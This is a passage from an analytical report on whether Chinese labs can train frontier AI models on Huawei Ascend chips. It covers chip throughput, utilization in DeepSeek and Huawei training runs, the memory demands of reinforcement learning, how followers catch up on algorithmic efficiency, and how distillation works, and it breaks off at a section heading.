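The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Newer Nvidia chips can also train with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which roughly double the speed and take up half the memory. The 910C doesn't support FP8 and instead offers 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), which Huawei considers comparably efficient. There is evidence that INT8 works for running a finished model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that an INT8 version of DeepSeek's R1 was about as accurate as the original on 16 benchmarks. Training in INT8 is harder because the values range from very large to very small, and evenly spaced whole numbers represent such a range poorly. A developer who trains in FP8 on B200s therefore has a larger advantage over one using 910Cs than the table shows. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950PR, does support FP8. According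 to Tom's Hardware, it was the only Chinese-made AI processor to do so when DeepSeek V4 came out in spring 2026.

Software is a bigger handicap. Programmers usually work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls small, highly tuned programs known as kernels, one for each kind of calculation. Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, CUDA, dates from 2007, and thousands of outside developers have improved it since. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, describe moving existing programs to CANN as "almost friction-free". But developers cited by Blablová and Rahman call CANN unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to keep their programs running.

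Independent technical papers from 2026 mostly support the developers' view. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, has only some of the CUDA version's features, and which ones vary by release. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) excludes Triton, a widely used language for writing kernels, from its comparison because Triton kernels are still far slower on Ascend than Huawei's own. Good engineers can work around such problems, and later users can often reuse their solutions, so the handicap should shrink. Tom's Hardware reports that CANN now has more than four million developers, though still far fewer than CUDA.

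### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs through a network that Huawei calls the Unified Bus. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold nothing but switches. Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips. Multiplying the specifications of the individual chips gives this comparison:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
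|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit peak | 289,000 TFLOP/s | 162,000 TFLOP/s | 1.8 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 580 TB/s | 2.1 |

As a single machine, the CloudMatrix is better on every measure listed. But it draws nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware, so each calculation uses about twice the electricity. That is a sensible trade for a country with plenty of power and good network engineers but no access to the best chipmaking equipment.

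The network seems good. Zuo and colleagues report that moving data between the system's 48 computers loses less than 3% of the bandwidth available inside one of them. Blablová and Rahman are less impressed because the Unified Bus has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's links.

But a CloudMatrix doesn't add to the number of chips in China. Each one uses 768 large processor dies, and Huawei is short of both dies and memory. Huawei is ahead when single machines are compared but far behind when national supplies are. The training run in the first table would also need 636 of these systems, which would have to exchange data over a slower, conventional network. Huawei is working on this problem, and The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the company's SuperPod technology will soon allow clusters of up to 100,000 Ascend chips.

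### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best-documented case of a strong model from a restricted chip is DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the export version of the H100 with slower links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, the experts, and only a few blocks process any given token. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion take part in each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, so

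C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on its cluster. That works out to 343 TFLOP/s per chip, 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, which has twice the peak throughput, so utilization was closer to 17%. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million, the source of the widely quoted "$6 million".

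These figures are consistent with each other, though some people doubted them, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general training formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, so a sceptic would have to argue that DeepSeek used much more text than it reported, or that its utilization was much worse.

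*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better but took 30.84 million chip-hours on the superior H100, 11 times V3's total. Most of the difference comes from the models' designs. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek's engineers also compensated for the H800's slow links by having chips calculate while they waited for data. They reported no failures that forced them to return to an earlier copy of the model.

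V3 is therefore good evidence that slower links don't rule out an efficient run. It is much weaker evidence about later frontier models, because the run was small. Grok 4's training is estimated to have taken about 150 times as much computation, which would have kept DeepSeek's cluster busy for more than 22 years at the same speed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

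### Training runs on Ascend

V3 used Nvidia chips, like most Chinese models. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first that a developer reported training entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, which the speech-technology company iFlytek released in January 2024. iFlytek followed it a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image on Ascend chips from start to finish, though training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a frontier language model.

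*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, that Huawei trained on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. The team first simulated around 10,000 designs to find one that suited the chip. Ascend chips can do a lot of arithmetic relative to the speed of their memory and links, so the team chose wide layers, which involve more arithmetic for each piece of data moved. Huawei reports that utilization rose from 18.9% on 4,000 chips to 30.0% on 6,000, and that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1.

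The improvement is credible, but the 30% is hard to reproduce. Huawei says that the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. By the usual approximation, that is

6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million ÷ 6,000 ≈ 57 TFLOP/s per chip

The Pangu team designed the model for the Ascend 910B, which has a peak of 376 TFLOP/s. With that peak, the calculation gives a utilization of 15%, half of what Huawei reports. It also gives half the reported value for the earlier, slower set-up, so Huawei may count operations that the approximation leaves out, such as the comparisons between distant words in a long text, or use a different peak.

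Comparing tokens processed per chip avoids the question of how to count operations. During V3's pre-training, DeepSeek's H800s each processed 1,540 tokens a second, while Huawei's Ascends each processed 243 for a model with almost the same number of active parameters. The H800 was therefore more than six times as fast, though its 16-bit peak is only 2.6 times as high. DeepSeek's use of FP8 probably explains part of the remaining gap, and Huawei may have trained on longer texts, which take more work per token. Even so, a count in H100-equivalents could easily overstate a 910B's contribution to a large training run in 2025 by a factor of two.

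The newer 910C has done better. In 2026 a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used it for further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that utilization was 11.67% with the published open-source set-up. The team raised it to 34.22% through software changes alone, as good as DeepSeek's result with V3. The run in the first table would need more than 730,000 910Cs at the lower utilization and about 250,000 at the higher.

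The changes show some of the work CANN's users have to do themselves. When the team measured a training step, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. The most time-consuming calculation was part of DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier words relevant to the current one. Its kernel left the chip's arithmetic units mostly idle while it moved data. The team built an AI agent to rewrite such kernels, which was harder because AI models are trained on far more CUDA code than Ascend code.

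Memory was also tight. A standard training method keeps three extra 32-bit numbers (12 bytes) for every parameter. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 19 terabytes, enough to fill 300 of the 64-gigabyte units in the team's cluster before anything else is stored. (The 910C has 128 gigabytes, so each unit is probably one of its two dies.) The team moved these numbers to ordinary computer memory and fetched them back a piece at a time. It also had to reject the scheduling method DeepSeek used for V3, because it keeps two portions of the model on each chip.

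This was a far smaller task than building the model, however. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government as saying the cluster had 1,000 chips. The team adapted an existing model to the mathematics of planning and logistics, and raised its average score on such problems from 70% to 77%.

The largest of these Ascend runs to pre-train a model from scratch was by China Telecom, a state-owned phone company. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a run on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, and Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the resulting model has 285 billion parameters. If the chips ran for 90 days at 35% utilization, they would perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times what DeepSeek-V3 needed and a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. China Telecom is now training models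 with over a trillion parameters on Ascend.

The Ascend can therefore train large language models as well as run them. But nobody has publicly shown a training run on Ascends at the scale of the first table. Going from 8,000 chips to 244,000 would bring more breakdowns, slower links between distant machines and probably lower utilization. Experience with small clusters gives only limited guidance on how much lower utilization would be.

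### What DeepSeek V4 ran on

The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* reports that DeepSeek trained V4, released in April 2026, on Nvidia chips, according to two anonymous people in the semiconductor industry. DeepSeek did not comment, and it was unclear where it had got the chips. Many people took V4's release as proof that China no longer needed Nvidia. DeepSeek had worked with Huawei before the launch, and Huawei's whole line of Ascend systems could run the model on the first day, but this concerned inference rather than training.

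In the Shenzhen project in June, Huawei chips refined a copy of DeepSeek's model after its release. Headlines added to the confusion by announcing that the chips had trained, or refined, DeepSeek's model. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, called the project a leap for self-reliance but noted that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference while struggling with training, which is far more complex.

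DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported on 3 November that DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Ascends. A plan is weaker evidence than a finished model, and there were already unconfirmed rumours that DeepSeek was training an earlier model, R2, on Ascends. But the chips are better now, and the new American rule on rentals gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to use them.

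Leading Chinese labs still largely train their models on Nvidia chips and then run them on domestic ones, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (September 2026). The Associated Press' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) likewise cites analysts who say that training in China often still relies on American chips. Labs do this by choice as well as necessity, since it makes sense for a company with both Nvidia and Ascend chips to use the Nvidia ones for training, where Ascends are weakest. Developers who prefer Nvidia chips for training might still manage with Ascends if they had to, at a higher cost.

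### Reinforcement learning needs memory

The calculation so far has treated all training as pre-training. Post-training is everything that comes after it, including RL. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total, but its share then grew quickly. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the Chinese start-up MiniMax spent three weeks on RL for its M1 model with 512 H800s. That is about 258,000 chip-hours, or 50 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's post-training took. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training will rise from about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. The 2026 figures are projections by outsiders, but even a much smaller shift would change which chips matter.

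During reinforcement learning (RL), a model spends most of its time generating attempts one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for each token. If a model has 37 billion active parameters of one byte each, an H100, which can read 3.3 terabytes a second, can go through them 89 times a second. Each token takes about 74 billion operations, so generating 89 tokens a second uses 6.6 TFLOP/s. This is less than 1% of the chip's 16-bit peak, because the processor is idle most of the time while the chip reads parameters from memory.

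Developers get around this by having the model write many attempts at once, because one reading of the parameters can serve all of them. But each attempt also needs memory for its own text so far, and attempts at difficult tasks are long. The chip runs out of memory, or of bandwidth to read it, well before its arithmetic units are busy. Some attempts also finish much later than others, which can leave the chips that adjust the parameters idle.

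Denain and Wu therefore assume much lower utilization for RL than for pre-training. Their main text gives 5 to 20% and their appendix gives 1 to 10%, and they don't explain the discrepancy. If half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the first table went into RL at 10% utilization and the other half into pre-training at 35%, the run would need 550,000 Ascend 910Cs instead of 244,000. American companies' chips also run at lower utilization during RL, so everyone needs more chips to train a frontier model, which will be hardest on those with the fewest.

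On the other hand, RL makes many of the chips in China more useful than you would expect from their H100-equivalents. A 910C has 76% of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed but 97% of its memory bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip when a CloudMatrix generated answers with DeepSeek's R1, while DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850. The conditions differed, and one figure comes from a manufacturer's test and the other from daily operation, but they show no sign of the sixfold disadvantage seen in pre-training. Nvidia's H20 is an even clearer example, because its slow arithmetic makes it poor at pre-training but its fast memory makes it very good at producing attempts for RL.

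RL also suits China's scattered stock of chips, because a data centre that generates attempts only has to send back the text and its scores. But the chips that adjust the parameters must still be closely connected, and every data centre needs regular updates of the model.

But Huawei has trouble getting fast memory. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT, the version of its new chip with faster memory, by 60% because components were scarce. A shift towards RL therefore helps China make better use of the chips it already has, while making the memory shortage a bigger problem for the chips it hopes to build.

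### One flagship or many models

In 2025, Heim compared a country with few AI chips to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but can't make many products, try out many new ones or supply a large market. He expected China to match the best American models that year, but thought the roughly tenfold American advantage in total computing power would matter more. With that advantage, the United States could run far more AI workers across its economy and explore more research ideas.

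Export controls can hardly prevent China from making one training run the size of Grok 4's, which would occupy 186,000 H100s for 90 days. China had about 1.82 million H100-equivalents inside its borders at the end of 2025, so the run would use about a tenth of them for that period, or 2.5% of their annual capacity. But the controls can make such a run difficult for any single company. A start-up with 6,000 H100-equivalents, about what Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia might have provided, would need more than seven years.

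Deployment takes far more chips, as Heim's argument implies. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to operate its models, according to The Straits Times. At about half an H100 each, they amount to 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 40 times the cluster that trained V3. (In principle, DeepSeek could use the same chips for training instead, and in 90 days they could do over 40% of the work in the first table, but then its customers would have to wait.)

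Heim's forecast for 2025 was too optimistic about China, since the gap in Epoch AI's data never fell below four months that year. One possible reason is that a flagship model depends on the experiments before its final training run. American labs can test many ideas and use only those that worked in the final run, while a lab with few chips has to guess more often or wait for others to publish. If so, a shortage of chips for experiments also delays the flagship, and the two halves of Heim's distinction are less separate than his factory comparison suggests. RL links them further because generating attempts uses the same high-memory chips that serve customers, so running popular products can slow down a lab's next model.

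Whether older chips are enough also depends on the size of the training run. Heim expected export controls to matter more if training runs kept growing, since a cluster of 100,000 B200s already corresponds to about 300,000 910Cs. A run ten times as large as Grok 4's would need 2.4 million 910Cs for 90 days at 35% utilization, more than twice the roughly 1.1 million that Huawei is estimated to produce in 2025 and 2026 combined.

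## What a follower can skip

The chip counts for Grok 4 are based on a follower repeating the leader's calculation, but a follower usually has less to do. A leading lab spends most of its research budget finding out which ideas work, and other labs can often learn the answer afterward for much less. Methods also improve every year, so reaching the same capability later takes less computation.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

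Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D) goes into final training runs. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on R&D computing, but MiniMax and Z.ai did when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million between October 2024 and September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million between July 2024 and June 2025.

The companies didn't disclose how much of this went into final runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the computation that each released model needed:

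cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. A lab pays for its research some months before the model appears, so the calculation covers models released in a period starting one quarter after the spending. The exact utilization and price were unknown, so the calculation was run 50,000 times with different plausible values. For OpenAI, it uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

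| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest of the money paid for trial runs, generating training data, and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

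A follower that already knows which ideas work can skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. This catch-up hypothesis predicts that MiniMax and Z.ai spend a higher share of their budgets on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is higher, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's.

Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and their shares are also far from exact. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%), but this figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services it bought from others, so including its own servers would lower its share.

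The share is also an imperfect test of the hypothesis because it doesn't reflect how much a follower spends in total. Z.ai spent about $190 million on everything except final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. A follower that spends a twentieth as much as the leader on both experiments and final runs saves a great deal, but its share is the same as the leader's.

### How much skipping can save

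Suppose that the final run is 10% of what a leader spends on developing a model. A follower that needs a final run of the same size but no experiments pays a tenth of the leader's cost. If it has to repeat a fraction s of the other work, it pays

follower's cost = 10% + s × 90%

of what the leader paid. Repeating a quarter of the work brings the cost to about a third, and repeating half brings it to 55%.

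Real followers seem to need far more than a tenth of the leader's budget. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million. A company that spent the same amount on final runs and divided its budget as MiniMax does would need $2.1 billion in total, or 42% of OpenAI's budget. With Z.ai's division, it would need $3.9 billion, or 78%. These figures probably overstate the cost of pure replication, since both companies also pursue their own ideas.

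Skipping experiments cuts a follower's costs more than it cuts the time needed to catch up. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho imagines a follower that understands a new model's methods on the day the model is released. The follower would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept working.

### How the knowledge spreads

ChinaTalk compares followers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The best-known way for a following lab to save work is to train on the outputs of the leader's models, but there are several others, and they differ in how much they help Chinese labs in particular.

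Published methods are the most open channel, and even an outline can be enough for a follower to get close. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI's Anson Ho, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Its program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took roughly half as much computation to train.

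Sometimes a follower mainly needs to know that something is possible. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about its training. But other labs now knew that teaching a model to think at length was worth the effort, and several had reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, whose R1 came out four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 perhaps ten times as much, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Anson Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks. If that rumour is true, a secret method can give only a very short head start over a lab with good staff and plenty of chips.

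Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller rivals such as the French company Mistral. Chinese labs probably gain less from such moves. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

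Data also gets cheaper. Leading labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and RL environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of grading the attempts. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Its example of a follower paying a tenth of the price is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have published the real discounts. The savings could be large, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. But a lab that waits for the discount starts training later.

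These channels narrow the gap only if they help followers more than leaders. If both sides become twice as efficient, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of its effective compute. Leaders also learn from followers. American labs read Chinese papers and can download and examine Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese labs can't examine closed American models in the same way.

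Some knowledge also stays within the company that developed it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. After accounting for compute and release date, they found that some companies persistently got more performance than others from the same compute. They conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that catch-up could slow substantially if leading companies keep their data and methods secret, although it would continue as long as the field shared some of its progress.

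Anson Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. This shows that copying hasn't made experiments unnecessary, but we can't tell how much it helps, because nobody knows how much more the two companies would have had to spend without it.

### The falling cost of a given capability

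The limit of a tenth applies if the follower's final run is as large as the leader's. A follower that starts a year later can use a smaller run, because algorithms and training data have improved. Estimates of this improvement range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

Catch-up efficiency is how fast the computation needed for a capability falls once someone has reached it. Frontier efficiency is how far improved methods advance a leader that is attempting something new. Catch-up should be faster, since the follower has a known target and can learn from models that have already reached it. Catch-up efficiency is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier efficiency directly would require training a huge model with outdated methods just for comparison. Researchers estimate frontier efficiency from trends instead.

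The figure of about three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict text. They fitted a formula in which errors fall as models get more parameters and more text, and each parameter and token counts for more every year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year.

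That figure covers only pre-training, so it leaves out progress in RL. The formula also assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which Anson Ho now calls clearly false. Correcting that assumption could make the estimated rate much slower.

The estimate of six times a year is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

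capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models of several sizes that a company had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

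The answer depends on k, and the three Llama families give different values for it. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from one (no progress) to 50.

The range of 16 to 60 times a year is for catch-up and comes from a simpler method that Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph". An analyst took models from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by score on the Artificial Analysis index. For each level of performance, the analyst picked every model that had reached it with less training compute than any model before, and drew a line through them. The median slope was 16 times a year. The average was nearly 60 when weighted by the analyst's judgement of how informative each level was.

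Two of Alibaba's models show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. At that pace, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of 40 in a year.

But the slopes vary from two times a year at one level to 30,000 times at another. One objection is that the result depends heavily on a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach some level, the next model to get there looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got there about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, though training had not become ten times as efficient in that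 week. On this view, catching up with Grok or Llama is a different task from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and a single rate doesn't describe either.

When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The objection therefore accounts for part of the weighted average but not the median. A related problem is that the data leave out many efficient closed models whose training compute is unknown. Including OpenAI's o1, for example, might have given Grok 3's level a much lower starting point.

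Newer models are also more likely to have trained on tasks like those in the tests. Many also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. The newer Qwen model costs more to run than its larger predecessor because it writes many more tokens. With such a model, a company short of chips uses less computation for training but loses some of that saving each time it answers a customer's question.

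The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the chip counts. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 244,000 Ascend 910Cs for 90 days. The table shows how many a company would need to reach the same capability a year later:

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | 910Cs needed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 81,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 41,000 |
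| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10 times | 24,000 |
| Catch-up, median | 16 times | 15,000 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 4,000 |

China Telecom has already trained a model on 8,192 Ascends, so at the fastest rate, a cluster that exists today could do the job. At the slowest rate, the job would take ten times as many chips as China Telecom used. Epoch AI's guess of ten times a year includes post-training and has an 80% range of two to 50 times.

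However, Grok 4 is easy to match with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month later and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A follower trying to match GPT-5 can't count on that reduction, because OpenAI has already made it.

The fastest rates may not apply at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked at scores on a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell by a factor of 50 over the period they studied, while the compute behind the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale. If they are right, a follower needs little compute to match what the leader could do some time ago, but a lot to keep up with the leader.

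Their result probably overstates the role of scale today. It leaves out reasoning models, which gained much from better methods, and it relies on outside guesses for the compute of closed models. The top model in their data, GPT-4.5, also gained relatively little from its enormous compute, much like the Llama and Grok models in the catch-up estimate.

### Does scarcity make Chinese labs more inventive?

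Chinese labs might also get ahead by inventing better methods themselves, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to try. DeepSeek is the best example. While a model writes, it keeps a record of all earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses this record and recovers what the model needs from it.

DeepSeek also found a cheaper way to do RL. Training has to judge whether an attempt at a task was better than expected, and a common method uses a second model to predict the expected score. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the second model with a comparison between several attempts at the same task:

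advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

In GRPO, if one attempt in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. MLA and GRPO both save memory, which fits the idea that DeepSeek chose its research in response to scarcity.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives DeepSeek credit for both and accepts part of the argument. A lab with little compute has a reason to gamble on unusual ideas that might save a lot of it, while a lab planning an enormous run may stick to familiar methods because it has more to lose if a gamble fails. But he thinks labs with more compute should find more innovations overall, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

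The record mostly supports him. Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models (nearly all modern language models use this design), the laws that predict how performance grows with compute, and reasoning models. Perhaps none of these ideas needed huge computing power at first, but they came from companies that had it. DeepSeek's inventions have also helped its competitors, because it published them.

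Comparisons of efficiency between companies are less conclusive. Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply that, among the larger models they studied, DeepSeek is about as efficient as Google and about seven times as efficient as Meta. That is impressive for a company with so few chips. But the coefficients also imply that OpenAI is more efficient than DeepSeek and that xAI is the most efficient of all, which is hard to reconcile with Grok 3's reputation for waste. Because the compute figures for closed models involve so much guesswork, the ranking is weak evidence for either side.

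Large labs have a further advantage if some innovations work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, it was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion of compute at any size, and together they reduced it less than tenfold. The researchers attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and amount of training text.

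A lab that can run only small experiments might therefore reject an idea that would have worked in a large run. It can also adopt an idea that works only in small ones. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Leaders with more chips can test for both mistakes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress has favoured large scales. That is too strong, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny runs to runs at least 100,000 times as large. The transformer is public, and DeepSeek trained V3 with about 250 times as much compute as the typical 2023 run for which Gundlach's team calculated the 88%, so Chinese labs already get most of the benefit from the known large-scale innovations. They are at a disadvantage in finding the next ones, and that disadvantage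 could grow as AI models take over more of the research, because the leading companies have the best models and the most chips to run them on.

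## What distillation adds

Distillation, the most disputed of a follower's savings, means training a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The practice is common and usually legitimate, since most labs distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Labs also distil one another's models without permission, and Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had done some of this with OpenAI's. The dispute with China is about scale, permission and how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

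### How one model learns from another

In the simplest version, a developer collects problems in the area it wants to improve and has the teacher solve them. It discards the wrong solutions and trains the student to imitate the rest. As in pre-training, the student predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(teacher's next token | problem and solution so far)

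where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1.

A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its answers alone. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, the student has only one or two tokens to learn from, with no hint of the method. Including the reasoning may add thousands of tokens, each an example of what to do next at that point in the problem. Language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, so a transcript of those steps is close to a record of the skill itself.

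RL provides much less guidance, because the model gets a single score for a whole attempt. Under DeepSeek's GRPO method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and tries each problem 16 times. It will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of the problems. If imitation first raises its success rate to 20%, that figure rises to 97%. The student's developer can therefore skip most of the long initial search that the teacher's developer had to pay for.

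A student model trained by imitation learns from situations the teacher encountered, but its own mistakes lead it into different ones. In a newer method, the student attempts the problem first and the teacher corrects it. When Alibaba compared the two on a Qwen3 model, the newer method scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition and imitation scored 55.0%. The newer method also used about a tenth of the computing that RL would have. But Alibaba owned both teacher and student, and the usual form of this method needs the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token, which the owner of a closed model can withhold. Microsoft researchers have found a version that works from text alone.

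A teacher model can also help in ways other than being imitated. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes developers using stronger models to write practice problems, remove errors from training data, and grade the student's attempts during RL. Grading is especially valuable where no simple check exists. For example, it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still has all its features after translation into another programming language.

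### The 800,000 examples

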